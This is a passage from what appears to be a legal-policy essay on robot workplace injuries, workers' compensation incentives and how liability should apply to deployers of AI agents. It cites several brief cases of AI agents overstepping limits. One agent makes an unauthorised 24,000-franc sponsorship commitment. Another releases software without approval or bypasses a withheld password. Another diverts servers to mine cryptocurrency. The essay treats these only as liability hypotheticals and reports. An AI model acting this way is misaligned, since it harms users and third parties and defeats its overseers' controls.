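Counting mistakes only after accidents also misses the shortcuts workers take on the many days when nobody gets hurt. If workers at two plants take the same shortcut and someone is injured only at the plant with a gap in its fence, the investigator there can truthfully write "human error", although the gap explains why only that plant had an injury. Accident databases cannot reveal this because they do not record shortcuts that caused no injury.

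In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a 2015 death that could easily count as human error. A driverless forklift at a water bottling company in Washington State sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that a warehouse coordinator went to remove a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. The manufacturer's instructions required him to make an emergency stop first, but he did not. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him.

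The state's investigators nevertheless recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures, train workers in the specific hazard, and carry out spot checks. These measures are sensible but rather weak, since they all depend on workers remembering a rule. A forklift that stayed still until someone pressed a restart button would have protected a worker who forgot. The manufacturer was better placed than the employer to provide this feature, so the accident may have been preventable even if the employer's training would not have prevented it.

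A worker may also know that he is breaking a rule without knowing how dangerous that is. This was probably true of the Michigan die-casting operator, since CDC (1985) reported that neither he nor his co-workers seemed to recognise that the pole was a hazard.

Schoonover and colleagues want a standard code for robot injuries, and Layne reported that BLS was considering one. A code would make accidents much easier to count. To judge whether employers could have prevented them, researchers would also need records of whether the guards were working, whether other workers had taken the same shortcut before, and whether a supervisor knew.

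## Compensation without fault and its effect on safety

Accident counts don't show whether robot safety standards prevent injuries. Economists have better evidence on whether employers prevent more injuries when injuries cost them money. Most American employers bear that cost through workers' compensation, the no-fault scheme that also protects them from most lawsuits by injured workers.

### The bargain behind workers' compensation

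Before workers' compensation, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer had three defences that could defeat an otherwise good claim. If the worker had also been careless, he recovered nothing, however small his part in the accident. If a fellow worker had caused the accident, the employer was not responsible. If the danger was an ordinary part of the job, the courts treated him as having accepted it when he took the job. The family of the Michigan die-casting operator would probably have lost on the first defence alone, since he had walked into a running robot cell.

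American states began to replace this system in the 1910s. In 1911 Wisconsin passed the first such law that stayed in force, and in 1948 Mississippi became the last of the then 48 states to pass one. Under these laws a worker only has to show that the injury arose from the job. The employer gives up the three defences, and the worker gives up the right to sue the employer for full damages.

The benefits are much smaller than full damages. In California they replace two-thirds of gross wages up to a weekly maximum, which was $1,215.27 in 2018 (Dolan, 2018, *What Rights Do Workers Have When They Get Hurt On The Job?*). A worker earning $1,200 a week would have received $800, and anyone earning more than about $1,820 would have reached the cap. The system also pays medical bills, but nothing for pain or lost enjoyment of life.

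Workers were still better insured against accidents than they had been under negligence law, but in three dangerous industries, employers recovered part of the new cost by lowering the wages of non-union workers. They had less success lowering the wages of union members.

An OSHA report posted online by the Teamsters union (2021) estimates that employers cover only about 20% of the financial cost of work injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation. Workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest. The employer's share is probably higher for robot accidents, because the estimate also counts diseases that take years to appear and are hard to trace to a job. Even so, an employer that compares the price of a fence around a robot with its own compensation costs leaves out much of the harm.

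### When someone can still sue the employer

Most states allow suits over deliberate harm but, like Michigan, define it narrowly. California's Labor Code lists more exceptions than Michigan's Act. A worker there can sue an employer that assaulted him, made an injury worse by concealing it, or knowingly ran a power press without its guard when a serious injury was probable.

The power press exception does not cover robots, so a Californian employer that took down the fence around a robot cell would normally still be protected from lawsuits. It could still face a penalty within the compensation system, because California raises a worker's benefits by half if the employer's serious and wilful misconduct caused the injury. Employers are not allowed to insure against this increase.

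Employers that fail to buy insurance lose the protection. In California, their workers can sue them, and the court presumes that the employer was negligent. The employer must then disprove negligence without using any of the three old defences. Texas lets private employers opt out of the system. Those that do also lose the three defences, but their workers still have to prove negligence.

The bar on suits does not cover every injury connected with a job. Corby Kuciemba said that she caught Covid-19 from her husband, who had caught it at work. A federal court dismissed the couple's case, holding that workers' compensation was the only remedy (Paul Hastings, *Federal court in California sidesteps employer take home liability for COVID*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that the compensation law did not bar her claim, because her illness was an injury of her own, but that the employer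 owed her no duty of care. She was outside the compensation bargain, so she kept the right to sue but had no benefits to fall back on. A third party harmed by an AI agent can also sue but has no such benefits.

### The claim against Litton

Because the bar on lawsuits protects only the employer, injured workers and their families sue the other companies involved, usually the maker of the machine. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals, a transfer vehicle struck Robert Williams from behind after he went up to the third level of Ford's automated store to investigate a malfunction. His estate accused Litton of carelessly designing, making and supplying the system.

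The bar on suits also hindered Litton's attempt to pass the loss on to Ford. One way to do this was contribution, which lets one wrongdoer make another pay its share, but Michigan's courts had already ruled that an employer protected by the compensation law owes none. The other was indemnity, which shifts the whole loss but in Michigan requires either an express contract or proof that the company seeking the money was free of fault. Litton had no such contract, and the estate's whole case was that Litton had been careless.

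Litton also asked the Michigan Supreme Court to divide the loss according to each company's fault. The court replied that any such change "must await legislative action".

In the mid-1990s, the Michigan legislature changed the law so that most defendants pay only their own percentage of the damages, and a jury can assign a percentage to an employer that the worker cannot sue. If Williams had died under the present rules, Litton could have asked the jury to assign part of the fault to Ford. Ford would still have paid nothing beyond workers' compensation, so the family would have lost Ford's share of the damages.

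A maker can also protect itself by having the employer promise in the sale contract to cover such claims. But *Cost Recovery Actions Involving Old Products* (2014), an article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, warns that a company relying on an indemnity clause in a sale of goods risks losing its case if it does not give notice before filing suit.

### The claim against Tesla and Fanuc

A more recent suit names the employer as well as the robot maker. On 22 July 2023 Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a Fanuc robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. While the engineer was trying to remove a motor from the base, the arm released and struck Hinterdobler. He alleges that it threw him to the floor and knocked him unconscious, and he is claiming $51 million.

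About $30 million of the worker's claim is for pain, suffering and emotional distress, according to Carscoops' *Worker Says Tesla Robot Knocked Him Out*. Workers' compensation would pay none of that $30 million. He also wants $7 million for past and future medical costs and $9 million for lost wages and earning capacity.

Hinterdobler filed the case in a state court in July 2025, and it moved to a federal court that September. Manufacturing Dive reported that Tesla then asked the court to dismiss it under the exclusive remedy rule. The latest reports, from autumn 2025, do not include a ruling. Tesla's argument looks strong because Hinterdobler accuses it of negligence, which the rule covers.

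That would leave Fanuc, but much of the reported evidence concerns Tesla. According to the complaint, Tesla had moved the robot to an area "not designated for such equipment" and introduced new rigging and safety procedures after the accident. Hinterdobler would have to show that something was also wrong with the robot or with Fanuc's warnings. Fanuc has faced such a claim before, apparently over Wanda Holbrook's death, according to The Independent. Holbrook's husband had an easier argument. According to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, he alleged that the robot should never have been able to reach the place where she was standing, so the accident itself proved a design defect.

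Even if Hinterdobler wins against Fanuc, he may not recover everything. Under a 1992 California Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault, even when the rest of the fault lies with an employer that nobody can sue. If a jury accepted the full $30 million and put 60% of the fault on Tesla and 40% on Fanuc, Fanuc would owe $12 million and nobody would pay the other $18 million.

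### How the employer's insurer gets its money back

When a manufacturer does pay, part of the money usually goes to the employer's insurer. The insurer has already paid the worker benefits, and the law lets it recover them when someone else is partly responsible for the injury, a right called subrogation. Depending on the state, the insurer can sue the manufacturer directly, join the worker's suit or take a share of what the worker wins.

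For example, suppose a robot maker settles for $900,000 after the insurer has paid $200,000 in benefits. After $300,000 in legal costs, the insurer takes back its $200,000 and the worker keeps $400,000. In many states the insurer can also treat that $400,000 as an advance on future benefits, so it pays nothing more until those benefits would have exceeded that amount.

When an injured worker wins damages from another company, the employer's insurer can recover the compensation it paid. This stops the worker from collecting twice for the same loss, but it can also weaken the employer's reason to prevent accidents. The recovery reduces the recorded cost of the claim, which reduces the employer's later premiums. An accident that both companies could have prevented may therefore cost the employer very little.

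California deals with this by making a careless employer bear its own share of the loss first. If the employer was 30% to blame for a loss of $900,000, its share is $270,000, and it can recover only benefits above that amount. In the example, it would recover nothing. Employers do not always recover their legal costs either. In *Cornell v. Columbus McKinnon Corporation et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused FedEx's request for its fees and expenses in connection with an injured employee's suit against an equipment maker.

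### How experience rating works

Compensation gives an employer a reason to prevent injuries only if injuries to its own workers affect what it pays. If every company in an industry paid the same rate, one that spent money on machine guards would share the savings with competitors that did not. Experience rating addresses this by basing each employer's premium partly on its own past claims.

An American insurer calculates a basic premium by applying a rate for the type of work, in dollars per $100, to the employer's payroll. It then multiplies that premium by a factor that compares the employer's claims with those expected of a similar business. A company with a $5 million payroll and a rate of $3 per $100 has a basic premium of $150,000. With an average record, its factor is 1.0 and it pays that amount. A worse record might raise the factor to 1.3 and the premium to $195,000. The factor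 normally reflects three years of claims, so one bad year can raise three annual premiums, in this case by a total of $135,000.

Small companies feel this much less. A business with ten workers may go for years without a serious injury and then have one through bad luck, so its record says little about how safe it is. Rating bureaus therefore give a small employer's own claims little weight. In simplified form:

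factor = weight × (actual claims ÷ expected claims) + (1 − weight)

The table applies this formula to two companies whose claims were both 50% higher than expected. The weights are illustrative.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Basic premium | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Weight on its own claims | 60% | 10% |
| Factor | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Extra premium per year | $45,000 | $750 |

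If a $20,000 fence would have kept claims at the expected level, the larger company would recover the cost in less than six months, and the smaller one in almost 27 years. Many of the smallest employers have no factor, while very large companies often insure themselves and pay for each injury directly. An insurer covering AI agents would likewise give little financial incentive to invest in safety to any deployer with little claims history.

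The bureaus' actual formula is more complicated, partly because it counts the first part of each claim more heavily than the rest. Ten small claims therefore raise the factor more than one large claim of the same total cost. This weighting makes sense because frequent accidents are better evidence of a dangerous workplace than a single costly one. It also gives employers a reason to keep small claims from being recorded.

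### Whether compensation reduces deaths

In theory, more generous benefits could make workplaces safer or more dangerous. They make injuries more expensive for employers, who may respond by investing in safety. But they also protect workers from some of the consequences of an injury, so workers may take less care or claim more often.

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, tested which effect was stronger. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with NIOSH's figures on deaths at work and examined how death rates varied with compensation benefits. They found that the employers' incentive was stronger, and estimated that death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

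Deaths are a good measure here because employers can rarely hide them, and few people risk their lives for a weekly benefit. The 20% figure is less certain because every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so the researchers had to use differences in benefits to estimate what would happen without it. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways that made work safer.

The original switch from negligence to compensation gives a more direct comparison, but the results are mixed. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states adopted compensation. But the economic historian Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. A likely reason is that miners worked in scattered underground rooms, out of sight of supervisors, and were paid by the ton. Mine owners could do little to make them more careful, whereas a factory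 owner could put a guard on a machine. Making someone pay for accidents therefore seems to improve safety more when that person can prevent them.

### Experience rating and suppressed claims

More recent studies of experience rating mostly find that claims fall. The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB) compared employers that had just become large enough for experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in similar industries. Three years after their first rating took effect, claims relative to employer size had fallen by 17% more at the newly rated employers.

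That looks like a large effect for small employers, whose premiums respond so weakly to their claims. Prevention may not explain all of it, because employers can also reduce claims by persuading injured workers not to make them. They might pay a medical bill themselves, keep the worker on full wages doing light tasks, or offer a team a bonus for a month without a recorded injury. In *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) made this one of the main questions of their research on small Californian employers.

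Evidence from British Columbia is consistent with some suppression of claims. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) reports that claims for medical care alone and for short absences fell when the province introduced experience rating in 1986, but costs did not change for most types of claim. Safer workplaces should also have fewer serious injuries, which would lower costs because serious injuries account for most of them. Minor claims are also the easiest to discourage. However, the incentive was modest, and employers may have prevented only the injuries that were cheapest to prevent.

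The Institute for Work & Health (2016), a Canadian research organisation, compared British Columbia's system with Ontario's. Claims fell further in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. The institute noted that experience rating may lead some organisations to focus on managing claim costs. Its web page *Experience rating* cites British Columbia research that found injured workers commonly fail to claim.

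A 2013 report for Ontario's compensation board concluded that claim suppression was a real problem but that nobody could measure it, according to Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*. The site, which campaigns for injured workers, adds that employers can protect their records by giving dangerous jobs to temporary workers, whose injuries count against the temp agency. The company then has a better record and a lower premium, although the work is just as dangerous.

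Reviews of the research disagree too. One review found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a later systematic review from 2022, found no clear evidence that economic incentives reduce injuries, although it missed some of the studies included in earlier reviews.

Comparing minor and serious claims, as with the Ohio robot claims, is one way to check for suppression, because a broken pelvis is harder to hide than a sprain.

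### Whether inspections reduce injuries

Researchers can test the effects of inspections more rigorously than those of compensation, because regulators sometimes choose which workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied businesses in high-injury industries in California from 1996 to 2006. The researchers compared 409 businesses that state inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar businesses in the same industry and region. After inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

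Despite the study's title, the comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which businesses had entered the draw but not been selected, so they had to choose the comparison businesses themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence as moderate rather than strong, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study also measured injuries by compensation claims, which employers can suppress.

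The same three researchers later studied a true lottery. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA used it to select workplaces for inspection from those with very high injury rates, often two to four times the national average. The researchers compared selected and unselected workplaces among 13,251 of these. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that selection reduced injuries involving time off work by 3% over about four years. For the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

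This effect is much smaller than the one in California and could be due to chance. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. But the comparison understates the effect, because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the losing workplaces within the next three years.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each inspection under the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Part of the increase over the earlier estimate probably comes from adjusting for those later inspections. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA would have spent roughly $4,250 to prevent each injury on the earlier estimate and $1,400 on the later one, not counting employers' spending on improvements. The researchers also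 calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

Suppressed injury reports are less of a worry here than with experience rating, because OSHA's inspectors audit an employer's injury records during a visit, which should make under-recording riskier. But the lottery doesn't show why inspections work. An inspector points out hazards, may impose a fine and reminds managers that another visit is possible, and any of these could change what an employer does.

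### Publicised penalties

Bad publicity may affect more employers than the penalties themselves. In 2009 OSHA adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection's penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. If safety improved more near the first company, publicity was the likely cause.

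Johnson found that a press release reduced violations by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also fell, which suggests that the improvement went beyond paperwork. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with research in which an ordinary inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%.

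Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, but that number depends heavily on how he converted the effect into inspections. In a draft, Johnson (2017) reported the same 73% reduction but gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. The finding applies most directly to penalties near the cutoff, and publicity might have less effect if press releases became routine.

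Employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. According to Johnson, this is because a press release helps workers who already have bargaining power to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Managers elsewhere may have read the same news but had less reason to fear their workers' response.

Even without a regulator, workers can make dangerous jobs expensive for employers by demanding higher pay. Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, estimated that American workers receive about $245 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous jobs, in 2004 dollars, or around 5% of all wages. An employer that makes a job safer can pay lower wages for it. This incentive works only if workers know the risks, and often they do not. The Michigan die-casting operator apparently did not know that the pole he worked beside was dangerous, so he could not have asked for more money to work there.

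Third parties lack even this imperfect protection. A customer whose data an AI agent exposes received no extra pay for the risk and usually could not have known that the deployer was using an agent.

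## Whether the law should treat an AI agent as a machine or as an employee

People who compare AI agents with factory robots can mean two things. They may be treating the agent as the robot, in which case the deployer has put dangerous equipment to work and owes the same duties an employer owes for a robot arm, such as guarding it and planning for mistakes. Or they may be treating the agent as a worker, in which case the deployer is liable for what it does wrong, as a courier company is liable for a careless driver.

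A claim about equipment depends on what the deployer did, including which permissions it gave the AI agent and which checks it set up, while a claim based on employment depends on what the worker did. Most robot safety law protects employees, but vicarious liability mainly helps outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a company's van. A third party harmed by an AI agent is also an outsider.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning that metaphors in law begin by liberating thought and often end by "enslaving it". She accepts that choosing an analogy is a policy decision, because a new technology always resembles several old things.

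### What vicarious liability requires

Suppose a courier company's driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the driver. She can also sue the company, even if it hired him carefully, trained him well and serviced the van. To win against the company, she has to show that the driver was its employee, that he committed a wrong, and that the wrong was connected to his work.

Courts decide whether someone is an employee mainly by looking at control. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that an employer controls both what the worker should achieve and how the work is done. A business that specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor, and it is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs.

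The employee must also have committed a wrong. If the driver was careful and the brakes failed through nobody's fault, he owes the cyclist nothing, so the company is not vicariously liable. Vicarious liability is therefore strict only for the employer. The cyclist need not prove that the company was careless, but in an ordinary accident case she must prove that the driver was.

An employee's act can be linked to the work even if the employer has forbidden it. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it, although his employer had told him in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing its work, though in a forbidden way.

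An employer is not vicariously liable, however, when an employee is off on personal business, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". A driver who leaves the route to buy a coffee has made a detour, and the company is still liable for harm he causes. If he drives to the coast to see friends, he is on a frolic, and the company is not liable. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had posted the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

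An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising someone. This is ordinary negligence, the same kind of claim that arises from treating an AI agent as equipment.

### Software cannot be negligent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law on legal agents, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than legal agents (quoted in Kolt, 2026). In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this with "at present" and that scholars disagree about whether it is right.

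A court that treated an AI agent as an employee would still have to find that the agent committed a wrong before it could hold the deployer vicariously liable. Only a legal person can owe a duty of care, so an AI agent cannot be negligent. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the stranger suffers a loss, but the agent has no liability for the deployer to take on. Wrongs that require intention, such as fraud, are even harder to establish.

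The best-known answer comes from Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depended on intention, a business could escape it by using AI.
2. The law already has ways of dealing with intentions that are hidden or missing. It treats people who know that harm is practically certain as if they wanted it, and it holds everyone to a standard of reasonable care whatever they were thinking.
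3. When the law does look into someone's actual state of mind, the best reason is to protect human freedom. For example, American prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats understood how the words would come across, so that other people are not afraid to speak. Software has no such freedom to protect.
4. Courts should therefore presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable results of what they do, and apply objective standards to the people and companies behind them.

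They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal can support either comparison. When they discuss a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they treat the model as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in training, filtering and testing it. This fits the comparison with a machine. But their rule against a lower duty of care suggests the comparison with an employee. If a firm would have to pay for a human bookkeeper's careless slip, it should have to pay when its AI agent makes the same slip. A deployer that took every reasonable precaution would escape liability if the law treated the agent as a machine, but not if it treated the agent as an employee.

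Other scholars fill the gap differently. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. O'Keefe et al. (2025) would place legal duties on AI agents themselves. An agent that breached a duty would then have committed the wrong that employer liability requires, but someone else would still have to pay the damages because an AI agent has no money.

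To apply an objective standard, a court must also decide how much skill to expect of an AI agent. Under the Restatement, a legal agent with special skills must meet a higher standard. Kolt warns that if the same rule applied to AI agents, large developers might avoid building specialised ones, leaving that work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products. A court could avoid this by asking what a competent human would have done in the same task, regardless of how the developer had marketed the AI agent. That test is harder to apply when AI agents do work no human could do, such as checking thousands of transactions a minute.

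### Lior's argument for making the principal pay

Lior is the clearest advocate of the employer comparison, and she uses it to argue for strict liability. Her premise is that AI systems are instruments people create for their own benefit. An AI system cannot be held liable or pay damages, so the law has to hold a human or a company liable instead. Scholars have compared AI to products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", but in her view each of these analogies leads to a search for whoever was in control, whom she calls the principal.

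The principal is also the only party that liability can influence. The principal can prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the AI system, while the victim can usually do nothing. Lior concludes that the principal should be liable for the harm under the rule that makes employers liable for harm caused by their employees.

The premises are reasonable, but comparing the deployer to an employer adds less to them than it seems to. An employer pays only when an employee has done wrong, so the comparison does not justify making a deployer pay for every accident. The premises about control and insurance might justify that, but they would apply equally if the law treated the AI agent as a machine.

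The comparison also leaves open who the principal is. A developer, a system provider and a deployer may each control part of what an AI agent does. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and AI contributions can be so entangled that nobody can trace a harmful act to its source. They would replace the search for a cause with strict or no-fault schemes that apply to whole enterprises or sectors.

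### How the control test rewards carelessness

An employer that has to pay for its drivers' accidents can respond by offering bonuses for safe driving, checking on the drivers and dismissing the worst. Kolt argues that none of these methods transfers well to AI agents.

- **Incentives.** An AI agent does not care about money unless someone designs it to, and an AI agent that wanted money for itself would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for. Many failures are also due to a lack of competence, which a bonus cannot fix.
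- **Monitoring.** AI agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Checking every step would defeat the purpose of using them, and a second AI agent assigned to watch the first may fail in the same ways.
- **Penalties.** Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software. Shutting an AI agent down may be expensive if a business depends on it.

A deployer has some powers over an AI agent that an employer lacks over an employee. It can withhold a permission completely and have the agent record everything it does. Using these powers is more like guarding a machine than managing a person.

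The control test causes a more serious problem. Suppose one company approves every payment its AI agent makes, and another lets its AI agent pay whomever it likes. The first company controls how the work is done, so it looks like an employer. The second looks like the customer of an independent contractor, so it might owe nothing. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warned that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt would instead divide liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it.

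### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

Yao's paper, from June 2026, tries to save the older rules by applying a different one to each kind of interaction.

| Type of case | Example | Closest existing rule | Who would normally answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person controls each step | A search engine | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
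| Joint planning: a person sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means | An AI agent that books travel | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if it failed to limit risky steps |
| Joint planning: the AI system advises and a person acts | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional reliance on expert advice | The professional, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
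| Autonomous drift: the AI system takes up an aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | An employee's frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

A court would classify the harmful step by reading the AI agent's log. It would check whether a person had set a goal, whether the recorded steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the act was high-risk and done without confirmation. If the log is missing or incomplete, the court should hold that against whichever company was responsible for keeping it.

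The main example is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The man could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao classifies this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had set, even though he had not authorised it. A general request for a speaking slot should not make him responsible for a five-figure commitment. A company that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step might be responsible.

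That seems fair to a private individual, but it works less well for a business. A deployer using an AI agent for its own purposes both sets the goal and grants the permissions, so the contractor rule would excuse it as the one who set the goal, while the missing spending cap would make it liable as the one who granted the permissions. Another difficulty with the contractor rule is that people injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor, whereas people injured by an AI agent can recover only if a court makes some other company pay.

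The comparison between drift and a frolic is also strained. The law excuses the employer because the employee has left the job to serve their own purposes, but an AI agent has no private life outside its work. Its drift comes from its training, its instructions or the material it has read. Yao ends up treating drift as a design defect, which is how the law would treat a fault in a machine. The scheme is still a proposal, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions.

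### Herbosch's case for treating AI agents as equipment

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the law already treats AI agents as tools and should continue to. He sees little point in making them legal persons, because their autonomy is real but limited and a human would have to represent them in any legal matter. He calls discussions of vicarious liability for AI agents "equally misplaced".

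In his account, a deployer today faces only negligence liability. Reasonable care varies with the setting, and the deployer need not take a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. He would make the deployer's duty depend on how free and well informed its choice was. A doctor who uses a scan-reading tool after a full explanation of its limits should face something close to strict liability for relying on it. Someone using a self-driving car cannot foresee all the ways it might fail, so that person's duty should be lighter.

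By contrast, Herbosch would normally hold developers strictly liable. He makes exceptions where the harm results from a deployer's informed choice, and where an AI agent brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it. In the second case, he suggests spreading the cost across society, for example through compulsory insurance, so that the victim does not bear it alone.

A duty that grows with knowledge could encourage deployers to stay ignorant. Herbosch partly addresses this by considering the deployer's expertise and the information it received from the developer. OSHA's test goes further because it covers what an employer could have discovered with reasonable diligence, and a court could apply the same test to deployers.

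The equipment comparison also leaves the victim with more to prove. She has to show that the deployer's carelessness caused her loss, and the deployer can reply that a human might have made the same mistake. Herbosch notes that American courts require her to show only that causation is more likely than not, and that some already relax this rule in medical cases. Under the employee comparison, she would still need to show that the AI agent's conduct fell below the standard and caused her loss, but she would not need to identify a missing precaution that would have prevented it.

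### What Moffatt and Mobley decided

Lawyers often cite two cases as evidence that companies answer for their AI systems. Neither settles which comparison is right.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus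 interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent. It did not hold the airline vicariously liable for a wrong by the chatbot, and it did not say whether the airline would still have been liable if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly. Moffatt was a customer, so the case offers little guidance on harm to third parties. The chatbot also only gave information, without acting on other systems. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

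*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal case in California about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of his discrimination case to continue. She accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent because he alleged that they had given it the job of rejecting candidates.

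The legal agent in that ruling is Workday, the company. Lin did not hold that software can be a legal agent or an employee. The ruling depends on federal discrimination statutes that count an employer's agents as employers, so it does not automatically extend to negligence. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims about the tools' effects proceed, because they do not require proof of intent.

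In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday can ask her to reconsider once both sides have gathered evidence. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

### One case under both comparisons

The AI agent in IMDA's account that released a software fix without approval is a useful test because it broke a rule to finish its assigned task. Suppose the company's software controls cooling in office buildings, and the release switches off a cold store, spoiling the medicines of a tenant who has no contract with the company. Liability depends on how the release happened, and on whether a court treats the company as the owner of equipment or as an employer whose AI agent must meet the standard of a reasonable engineer.

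| What happened | Company as owner of equipment | Company as employer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent had the password for releases and only an instruction not to use it. | Probably liable: withholding the password would have cost little. | Liable: a reasonable engineer would have waited for approval. |
| The company withheld the password, but the AI agent got in through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. | Probably not liable: it took reasonable care. | Liable, for the same reason as above. |
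| The head of engineering approved the release, which contained a fault that no competent engineer would have noticed. | Not liable. | Not liable: nobody fell below the standard. |
| The AI agent abandoned the repair and used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, which shut down the cooling. | Liable if reasonable limits would have prevented it. | Uncertain: this resembles a frolic. |

In the first two situations, the approval rule would not protect the company from liability as an employer, because the AI agent was doing its assigned job in a forbidden way, like the bus driver in *Limpus*. The tenant could even cite the rule as evidence that the company controlled how the work was done.

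The choice of comparison matters most in the second situation, where the company was careful but the AI agent still did something that would have been plainly wrong for a person. This is close to the question that IMDA's group left open. The employee comparison makes the company liable if courts accept an objective standard for the AI agent's conduct. Equipment law would do so only if it imposed strict liability, as the British rule in *Stark* did for defective work equipment. In the third situation, the tenant would need strict liability that did not depend on anyone's conduct.

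The cryptocurrency example shows that the employee comparison can also protect the deployer. The further an AI agent strays from its task, the more its behaviour resembles a frolic, and the weaker the tenant's claim becomes. This makes little sense for software, because the AI agent has no purposes of its own that would justify releasing its deployer from responsibility. A court that adopted the employee comparison would have good reason to leave out the frolic exception.

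## The law that applies to deployers of AI agents now

As of December 2026, in both the European Union and the United States, a third party who wants damages from the deployer of an AI agent usually has to prove that the deployer was careless. The main exception is in Europe, where a deployer that builds or alters an agent can be liable as its manufacturer, no matter how careful the deployer was. Neither jurisdiction holds deployers liable for an agent's mistakes in the way that employers are liable for their employees' mistakes.

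### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

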